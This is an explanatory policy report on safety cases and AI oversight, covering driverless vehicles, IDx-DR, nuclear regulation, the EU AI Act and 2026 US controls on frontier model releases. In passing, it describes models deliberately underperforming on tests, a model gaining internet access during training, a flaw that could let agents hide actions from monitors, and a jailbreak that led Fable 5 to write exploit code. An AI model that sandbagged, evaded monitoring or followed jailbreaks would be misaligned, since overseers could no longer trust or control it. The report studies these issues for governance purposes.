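| Staff at a control room can help stranded passengers | Tests of the mobile signal | The signal covers the whole route | Unknown until someone measures it |
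| The doors do not trap passengers | Door tests | Passengers board at ordinary speed | Doubtful: hospital patients may be slower |

This decision doesn't change the shuttle's driving record, so a regulator who saw only a total of miles without an injury would have no reason to object. The safety case shows which work the university has to repeat, and sometimes an easier alternative. For example, if the shuttle slows to 15 miles per hour at the bend, the first step of the argument holds there again. The tests of the backup system remain useful, but the engineers also need a rule that keeps the shuttle off the crossing unless there is room for it on the other side, and a plan for a failure on the tracks.

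A safety case can still omit a danger that nobody thought of. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a minor side collision, which is sensible only if nobody is under the car. A reviewer might have questioned that assumption if it had been written down, but someone would first have had to notice they were making it.

### What California asks to see

For the permits described earlier, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". The wording closely follows a definition that Britain's Ministry of Defence has used since the 2000s.

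The evidence must cover five areas: faults in the equipment, dangers that arise even when everything works as designed, the safety of the AI itself, cybersecurity, and daily operations. The company must also address 14 more specific elements, from maintenance to misuse by passengers. For example, a company that uses remote staff must state the average and longest delays in their connection to the vehicle and explain how it tested that operations remain safe with those delays. The company must also give examples of safety incidents it has detected and say how it dealt with them. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires applicants for deployment to justify leaving out any element they think doesn't apply.

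The company submits a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, so officials may not see all the underlying evidence unless they ask for more. Covington says that the DMV will evaluate the substance and may bring in outside technical help. By contrast, the federal regulator, NHTSA, has for nearly a decade encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. In Texas, the lorry developer Aurora decided for itself that the safety case for its first driverless route was complete, and announced this in April 2025.

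The best-known standard for an autonomous vehicle's safety case is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. Phil Koopman led the drafting. The standard contains long lists of topics the case must address, along with common mistakes, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate, so an assessor can find that a case is complete and well argued without deciding how much risk the public should bear.

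Under UL 4600, companies should also keep testing their claims after release, using safety performance indicators. The university might claim, for example, that a pedestrian appears inside the shuttle's stopping distance on fewer than one trip in 1,000. If staff count five such trips in the first 1,000, they learn before anyone is hurt that the claim is probably wrong. California's rules also call for such indicators.

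### Safety cases for frontier models

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that developers could use safety cases to govern themselves and that governments could use them in regulation. But developers cannot list everything people will ask a frontier model to do, so proposals concentrate on a few catastrophic outcomes. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments by the reason the catastrophe would not happen.

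The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks the ability to cause the harm. To argue this for a cyberattack, a developer breaks the attack into stages, tests the model on each with the best tools and instructions available, and shows that it fails at a stage the attacker cannot skip. This argument doesn't depend on safeguards, so it holds even if someone steals the model. But it fails once models become capable enough, and it assumes that the model performed as well as it could on the tests. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical future model whose developer could no longer rule out that it was deliberately underperforming on tests, which would make low scores weak evidence of inability.

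If the model does have the ability, the developer can argue that **safeguards prevent the harm**. Safeguards against misuse might include training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and closing suspicious accounts. The developer has to estimate how many people will try to get round them, how many will succeed and how much damage each could do. If 1,000 people try in a year and the safeguards stop 99 percent, ten get through. If someone publishes a trick that halves the safeguards' success rate, about 500 get through, so the developer also has to show how quickly it would notice and repair the gap. The estimate covers only the kinds of misuse that someone has listed, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations do not list them systematically. Other safeguards limit what the model itself can reach, in case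 the danger comes from the model and not from a user.

A developer may also argue that the model **can be trusted**, meaning that it could cause a catastrophe but will not. This is the hardest argument to support. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model can recognise a test, and methods for reading a model's intentions from its internal workings are immature. Clymer and colleagues add a fourth category for much more powerful systems, in which people would defer to AI advisers they had found credible. The safety case would then depend on showing that the advisers are credible.

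Few complete cases are public. Anthropic's sketches were illustrations, with their assumptions stated. In October 2025, five months after its Claude Opus 4 model went on sale, the company published a longer assessment of the risk that the model would sabotage work from within. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR broadly agreed in a published review.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, concerns an earlier stage, when a model is still being trained. The company said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. Ideally, it said, this documentation would be a safety case. But it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be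 hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding cheating, test the barriers around a model and keep records that nobody can alter. They should also have an alert system that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model.

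When OpenAI issued the guidelines, it had paused training of its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training on October 1, three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By November 18 it was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before employees can use it outside research, and again before public release. It names an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the reviewers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had suggested that a company might have to submit a safety case to its regulator before a large training run, as the builder of a nuclear plant does. A safety case written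 for internal review may look like one written for a regulator, but only a regulator's refusal would bind a company that disagreed.

### The Nimrod and the problem of belief

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct, a risk that had existed for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier, with a second company as independent adviser.

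In the Nimrod Review of 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger and had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the format encourages the mistake. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so she would have engineers look for ways it could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having people who know the equipment write them, and calling them "risk cases" to change the question their writers ask.

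AI companies have a similar incentive and much less time. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who led the writing of the safety reports published with its models, wrote that the company was failing to take the care he thought necessary as it moved from launch to launch, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. That is one person's judgment, and OpenAI did hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had not met its safety standards.

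Outsiders can help by looking for flaws in the argument. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, which would invalidate any safety case that assumed every action was monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

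### How confident should a reviewer be?

A reviewer may be fairly sure of every step in a safety case and still not know how sure to be of the conclusion. Suppose a case depends on all ten of its steps, and the reviewer is 95 percent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer's confidence that all ten steps hold should be 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. If every doubt depends on the same question, such as whether a laboratory reported its results honestly, it should be 95 percent. If no two steps could fail together, the ten 5 percent chances of failure add up to 50 percent, which leaves 50 percent confidence in the conclusion. The reviewer usually doesn't know how the doubts are related, and so can't work out the right figure.

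In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed the published methods for calculating confidence in a safety case's argument. They showed that the methods can give implausible results, and advised against relying on them without further validation. A regulator can still use a safety case without an overall confidence figure, by asking which step has the weakest support and what evidence would show it to be false. But two competent reviewers may then reach different decisions, and an applicant cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

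Few regulators have enough expertise to ask those questions. California can hire outside specialists to read a safety case for a car. For a frontier model, many of the specialists work for the developers, and the evidence may come from tests that only the developer can run. In a later proposal, OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies show their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. They would define the levels partly by how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the scores OpenAI published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. It also reports that the proposal does not settle how it would be enforced.

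*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which aims to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, defines a safety case as concerning deployment "in a given context". A case for a chatbot that answers questions would therefore need revision before the same model could operate a company's computers, as the shuttle's case did when its route changed.

### Whether safety cases make things safer

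The evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is thin. In a 2017 report for NASA, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 publications and interviewed about a dozen practitioners. Much of the support they found for the method was experience and professional opinion. This is some evidence, but it comes largely from people who chose to work with safety cases.

Nobody can say how much safety cases improved safety in Britain's offshore oil industry. Britain has had no platform fire on the scale of Piper Alpha since it introduced them, but it also moved offshore safety to a new regulator and required emergency valves on pipelines. Elsewhere, serious accidents have happened both with and without safety cases. Australia required them when a well at its Montara field blew out in 2009 and leaked oil for more than ten weeks. The United States did not require them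 offshore, and 11 people died there when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010.

The record for AI is even shorter, since California's requirement dates from April 2026 and OpenAI's process from that autumn. A better test would be to give some reviewers safety cases with planted flaws, give others only the test results, and compare how many flaws each group finds. That would show whether safety cases help people notice bad arguments, which is easier to establish than an effect on rare accidents.

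## When may an AI system work in a clinic, a power plant or another ordinary facility?

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose some of their sight each year. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the program reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined on the recommended schedule.

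The authorisation limits the task, the patients and the users. Health care providers may use IDx-DR only to look for more than mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. A version that the FDA cleared in 2021 was also limited to one camera, the Topcon NW400, according to a copy of the record published by the software consultancy Innolitics. In 2018 the FDA advised against using IDx-DR on pregnant patients, because retinopathy can worsen very quickly in pregnancy.

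### A trial in ten doctors' offices

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, in primary care. An almost identical program had found 97 percent of cases in a laboratory, but the trial's conditions were harder. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten sites, where existing staff photographed their eyes after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded these to provide the correct answers against which the software was judged. The software did not change during the trial. Abràmoff had founded the company that made it, so the authors had an interest in the result.

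Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the program identified 173 of them. After a statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of such patients it detects) was 87.2 percent, and its specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears) was 90.7 percent. Both figures exceeded the thresholds of 85 and 82.5 percent that the researchers had discussed with the FDA beforehand. But with only 198 patients in the diseased group, the 95 percent range for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure may be below the threshold. The program did better on the most urgent cases, finding 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was in danger.

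Another 33 of 852 patients, about 4 percent, got no diagnosis because the program rejected their photographs as unusable. Ten of them had the disease. More than a third of patients needed at least one repeat attempt, and nearly a quarter needed eye drops to widen their pupils. A laboratory test on clear, stored photographs would not have revealed these problems.

The fall in sensitivity from 97 to 87 percent shows why a device needs testing where people will use it. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the fall partly to less experienced photographers and a more ordinary mix of patients. But the experts' pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina as the program's did. That stricter standard would have lowered the score in a laboratory too, so the move to the clinic explains only part of the difference. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* reflects the concern about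 test conditions by requiring makers of later devices of the same type to describe the patients and the clinical environment in which they tested their software.

Even with the same accuracy, the program is also less useful at clinics where fewer patients have the disease. In the trial, 73 percent of the patients it flagged had the disease. About a quarter of all the patients had it, partly because the researchers deliberately recruited people at higher risk. At a clinic where only one patient in ten has it, the program would correctly refer 87 out of 1,000 patients and wrongly refer 84, so about half of its referrals would be unnecessary.

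The program was also designed to find only one disease, retinopathy, so it did not flag six of the eleven patients in the trial who had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. A patient who hears that the test was clear may not know that it checked only for retinopathy, and may skip the full examination that could have found glaucoma.

### What use since 2018 has shown

The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells the program as LumineticsCore. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the company reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the program. That count is a poor guide to how many patients the clinics test. The company also accepts liability by contract, which the review calls exceptional.

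There is better evidence that the program gets more people tested. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in ACCESS, a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, 100 percent of the group offered the program completed their screening, compared with 22 percent of those whose doctors referred them to a specialist in the usual way. But the participants were 8 to 21 years old, and the FDA had authorised the program only for older patients. Testing can save someone's sight only if treatment follows, and 16 of the 25 participants with an abnormal result went on to see a specialist.

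New equipment has required new evidence. Digital Diagnostics wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina, so in 2023 it funded another study at eight primary-care sites, with FDA advice on the design (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*). Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for a rival company, also report three trials of that company's product with more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

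### Software that changes after approval

Each new version of a medical program may need its own clearance. The 2021 version of IDx-DR took 181 days to clear, according to 510k Database's *K203629 IDx-DR*, and Digital Diagnostics' *510(k) Summary K213037* (2022) supported an application for the next version. A wait that long is workable for a company that updates its software once a year, but not for one that wants to retrain it every month.

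Since December 2022, US law has let a maker include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the changes the maker intends, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Suppose a company plans to retrain its retinal software every six months. It might promise to test each version on 200 new patients with the disease and release that version only if it detects the disease in at least 85 percent of them, with a similar test for healthy patients. The plan would not let the company start diagnosing glaucoma, because that is a different use.

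The FDA has to examine the testing rules in such a plan as carefully as the software. A retrained version with a true detection rate of 82 percent has about a 16 percent chance of reaching 85 percent on 200 patients by luck. If the company tests ten such versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is more than 80 percent. The company should have to report its failed attempts as well as the version that passed.

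California's driverless-car rules, which let companies update their software without separate approval, have no close equivalent.

### Systems that write their own answers

The same law covers generative systems, which compose text or images instead of choosing from a few fixed results. The FDA first asks what the maker intends the product to do, and judges this largely by the maker's claims, so a chatbot sold to treat depression is a medical device, but a general chatbot that people ask about depression usually is not.

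A 2016 law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided it does not analyse medical images and the clinician can independently review the reasons for its advice. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach, saying it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption. IDx-DR could not have used the exemption, because it reads images and the staff who operate it cannot check its diagnosis.

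In November 2025 the FDA asked outside advisers how to judge a hypothetical AI therapist for adults with depression. It had then authorised no generative AI device for mental health. A trial like the one for IDx-DR would not suit an AI therapist well, because IDx-DR gives one of three results and experts can usually agree on which is right. An AI therapist might exchange thousands of messages with a patient, and a reply that is harmless to one patient could be dangerous to another who mentioned suicide the week before.

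### Advice before control in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators also more readily accept software that advises people than software that acts on its own. They do not object to automation as such, and reactors already shut down automatically when a temperature or pressure passes a set limit. But those shutdown systems follow fixed rules that operators can memorise and engineers can analyse. Engineers usually cannot fully explain how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its output.

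The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published their shared view in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. The regulators sort uses by how serious a failure would be and how autonomously the system acts. The examples in the first row below are illustrations, and those in the second row are the regulators' own.

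| If the system fails | A person can check the output first | The system acts with little or no human checking |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no effect on safety | Searching a plant's documents | Adjusting the heating in an office block |
| Possibly serious effect on safety | Helping to design or maintain a safety system | Controlling or protecting the reactor |

AI advice is easier to oversee than AI control because people have time to check it before acting. An engineer can compare a suggested repair schedule with the manual, but no one can review a control decision that takes effect within a second. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) add that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. They conclude that justifying the use of AI would be "very challenging"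 where the consequences of failure are very high.

A designer can avoid part of this problem by making the plant's safety depend on a system other than the AI. For example, an AI controller might adjust a reactor's power only between 95 and 100 percent, while a simple conventional system enforces those limits and can shut the reactor down. The regulator can then concentrate on the conventional system. This works only if the reactor stays safe whatever the AI does within the limits, including swinging the power rapidly between them.

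One weakness of advisory systems is that people stop checking advice that is usually right. Suppose a system gives bad advice once in 100 times and an engineer catches nine out of ten errors. One recommendation in 1,000 then does harm. If the engineer grows complacent and catches only half of them, the figure rises to one in 200, even though the software is no worse. Even advice on ordinary equipment can affect safety. If a plant follows an AI system's advice to service its turbines less often, they may fail more often and force reactor shutdowns, which put extra demands on safety systems.

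In the United States, existing nuclear rules leave room for many of these uses. The Southwest Research Institute examined them for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and found possible gaps in 71 of more than 500 regulatory guides. Most of the rules require someone to complete an action or calculation without specifying who must do it or how, according to Nuclear Engineering International. One exception is that companies must use physics to model emergency cooling systems, so a program that has only learned patterns from data would not qualify. The NRC still describes its framework as generally sufficient.

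An NRC working group prefers to write guidance topic by topic and ranked new rules among its least desirable options (Dennis 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). This approach avoids detailed rules for uses that may never appear. But Dennis, who leads the work, acknowledges that without guidance, neither applicants nor reviewers can easily tell whether an application is complete.

Practice so far follows the same order. *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the start-up Atomic Canyon and industry groups made an assistant for searching plant documents available across the American commercial fleet. Automated reactor control is at a much earlier stage. In September, engineers at Purdue University became the first in the United States to adjust a reactor's power remotely and automatically in an experiment (Patel, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor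 Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, 2026). Their research reactor produces about 10 kilowatts of heat, compared with about 3 million kilowatts for a large power station.

Real-time monitoring falls between the two. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise on AI that spots unusual readings in a running plant, which might allow operators to work closer to the plant's limits. The participants, who included regulators and plant operators, found that an AI system's ability to explain itself would not be enough where the stakes were high. They wanted independent safeguards, such as a physics model that checks the AI's conclusions.

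### Language models and licensing documents

Errors in an application to build a reactor can end up in the plant. In 2025 the US government set a maximum of 18 months for licensing commercial reactor designs, according to Nuclear News' *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025), and national laboratories and companies began using language models to draft applications faster. Bill Gates, who founded TerraPower, said in October 2026 that the company uses AI to check its designs and help with NRC permits for the Natrium reactor in Wyoming.

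The argument for using AI to prepare nuclear licensing documents is that it saves time. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy announced that an AI tool had turned an existing safety analysis into a 208-page licensing document in one day. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that a team would normally need four to six weeks. The tool also listed information that a full application would still need, according to Smith (2026) in *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing*. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that AI gets such work "between 70 and 90%" of the way and that the expert remains responsible for it. He said faster drafting leaves more time to develop and test safety measures.

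In a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf object that this mistakes the purpose of licensing. The documents record how the people responsible for a plant came to understand and control its risks, and a company that generates them with AI may never gain that understanding. They also warn that a language model can produce convincing text with small errors in a dose limit or safety standard. Reviewers tend to trust such text, and checking it properly could take longer than writing it. A NASA review they cite found no substantiated evidence that language models can write the arguments in a safety case.

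Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite a test in which leading models answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, but those models were from 2024, and answering from memory is a different task from rewriting a document that engineers supply. Their claim that AI made experienced programmers 19 percent slower is based on tools from early 2025. But the point about understanding doesn't depend on the error rate. Engineers who have to write down why a pump cannot fail may realise that it can, and may miss this if they only approve a fluent paragraph on the subject.

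The Energy Department's test does little to answer this objection, because people had already done the safety analysis. It also covered only chapter 5 of an application, according to Nuclear News. The test is good evidence that software can convert a document from one format to another, but not that software can work out whether a reactor is safe. A useful list of gaps may still help engineers think.

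The NRC wants its reviewers to use AI to find information faster, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. If applicants and reviewers relied on similar models, both might miss the same omission.

### Europe's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, ties legal duties to particular uses of AI across the whole economy. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a lift, or is itself such a product, as many medical devices are. It can also be high-risk because its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, the triage of emergency patients, and safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. A language model is therefore high-risk when it ranks job applicants but not when it books rooms for their interviews.

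Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which is also used on other products, such as toys. For most uses on the list, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems and for products whose safety laws already require one.

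The provider of a hiring program therefore needs no licence to start selling it. A medical scanner that needs an outside certificate is closer to a licensed product, although the certificate often comes from a private company designated by a government. In either case, a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, unless the provider specified the change in advance and included it in the first assessment. The FDA's change control plans work in much the same way.

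The Act also lets providers test listed systems in real-world conditions before completing the assessment. The provider must submit a plan to the national authority and register the test. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the test can usually go ahead, much as a new drug could under the 1938 American law. A test can last up to six months and be extended by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, except in some police uses, and can withdraw at any time.

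The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard any decision the system makes. This is easy for a hiring program, since a recruiter can reconsider a rejected applicant. It would be much harder for a system that controls pressure in a gas network, where a mistake could cause an explosion before anyone could intervene.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products, but the technical standards that providers need were late. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products. Most systems on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so the delay gives companies more time to sell systems that may never need an assessment.

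### When nobody can list the uses

If a hospital sets up a general-purpose chatbot to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first, it takes on the duties of a provider, because triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It must then document the accuracy and design of a model that another company trained. If that company has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it can decline to hand over the documentation the hospital needs. The hospital may then have to give up the plan, which could be the right result.

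The Act works less well if a nurse types a patient's symptoms into the same chatbot on a phone. The patient may be in just as much danger, but the hospital never chose this use and the developer never intended it, so neither has assessed it. American device law has a similar gap because it also depends heavily on the maker's stated purpose for the product.

Regulators could not close this gap by testing every use first. IDx-DR needed a trial with 900 patients for one disease and one type of photograph. Testing a thousand medical uses on the same scale would require 900,000 patients, and the developer would probably have replaced the model before the trials finished.

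Since August 2025, the AI Act has therefore placed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval before release. These duties apply whatever the declared use. This matters most for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack will not declare that purpose to a regulator.

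## How have governments controlled the release of frontier models?

The European Union imposes duties on developers of the most capable models but lets each company decide when to release one. At the start of 2026, the United States also largely left that decision to companies. By July, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks and had persuaded OpenAI to delay a launch while officials tested the model. No law required either company to get approval before release.

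### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. That ability helps defenders as much as attackers, because defenders must find a flaw before they can repair it. Anthropic voluntarily withheld the model from the general public and gave it to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could strengthen their defences.

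President Trump had mostly kept the federal government out of the industry until then, and PYMNTS attributes his change of course to the powerful new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He planned to sign an executive order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly because technology executives objected to the draft. The order he signed on June 2 was narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

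*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that tests how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may help the government choose those partners.

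If a developer planned to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on October 1, government testers could start work on September 1. The order contains no timetable for any later public release, no safety standard the model must meet and no procedure for refusing it. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus would not qualify.

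The order expressly authorises no mandatory licence, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have created one this way without authority from an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Google and Microsoft had already agreed voluntarily in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

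### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

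The letter relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. These controls can also apply inside the country, and this order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. A report by Amazon researchers turned out to have prompted the letter. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

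Whether this justified a recall depends on how much the jailbreak added to what people could already do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws. All eight models the company tested could write the same demonstration code, including one of its own older, small models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the order kept nothing from foreigners that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other laboratories could repeat the test if they had Amazon's report. In the government's defence, officials had to act before anyone knew whether the jailbreak would unlock something worse.

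Anthropic also objected to the standard. It thinks no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling a model over one narrow example would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to all companies. The company said it supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a clear and transparent process.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

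On June 26 the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day. California can suspend a driverless-car permit only on grounds listed in its regulations, and the company can demand a hearing. Anthropic, by contrast, got the controls lifted by negotiating, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government would have accepted a weaker classifier.

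### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still under restriction, OpenAI was about to release a new series, GPT-5.6. It showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would begin with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day.

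About 20 partners had access at first. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Officials scrutinized the strongest version's abilities in biology and coding as well as its cyber skills, so their review went beyond the order's criterion. Axios reported on July 8, twelve days after the preview began, that the administration had approved a broad launch.

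Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI's announcement mentions only that it shared their names with the government, whereas PYMNTS reports that the administration would decide who got access at first. A company that only has to report its customers to the government keeps more control than one that needs approval for each of them.

Quartz judges that the restrictions went beyond the June order. The order gives the government access before other trusted partners, but in this case the partners already had the model and the government was delaying everyone else's access. The review framework that the order called for also didn't exist yet.

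This is de facto licensing, at least in this case, since OpenAI waited for approval that no law required. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, on the day the preview began, says the June order set up an involuntary licensing regime in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion.

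OpenAI said it agreed because a short delay offered the best route to wide availability. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. Conner says the company agreed because it had just watched the government take away a competitor's newest product. Both explanations could be true. One delayed launch does not establish that companies will wait every time, especially if the government asks for months instead of days.

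### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its review framework by the August 1 deadline. An official confirmed this on August 3 and said the White House would discuss the framework with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It did not disclose the testing metrics either (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026).

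The White House showed the framework to a select group of technology companies. It generally left out smaller companies and those that publish their models for anyone to download, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). In early September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the document and learn the legal authority behind it.

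The White House framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know: which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating developer may share a model with a foreign government. The last question affects Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. By early December, there was no sign that the White House had published the framework.

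In the meantime, the administration added a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of its board review the results.

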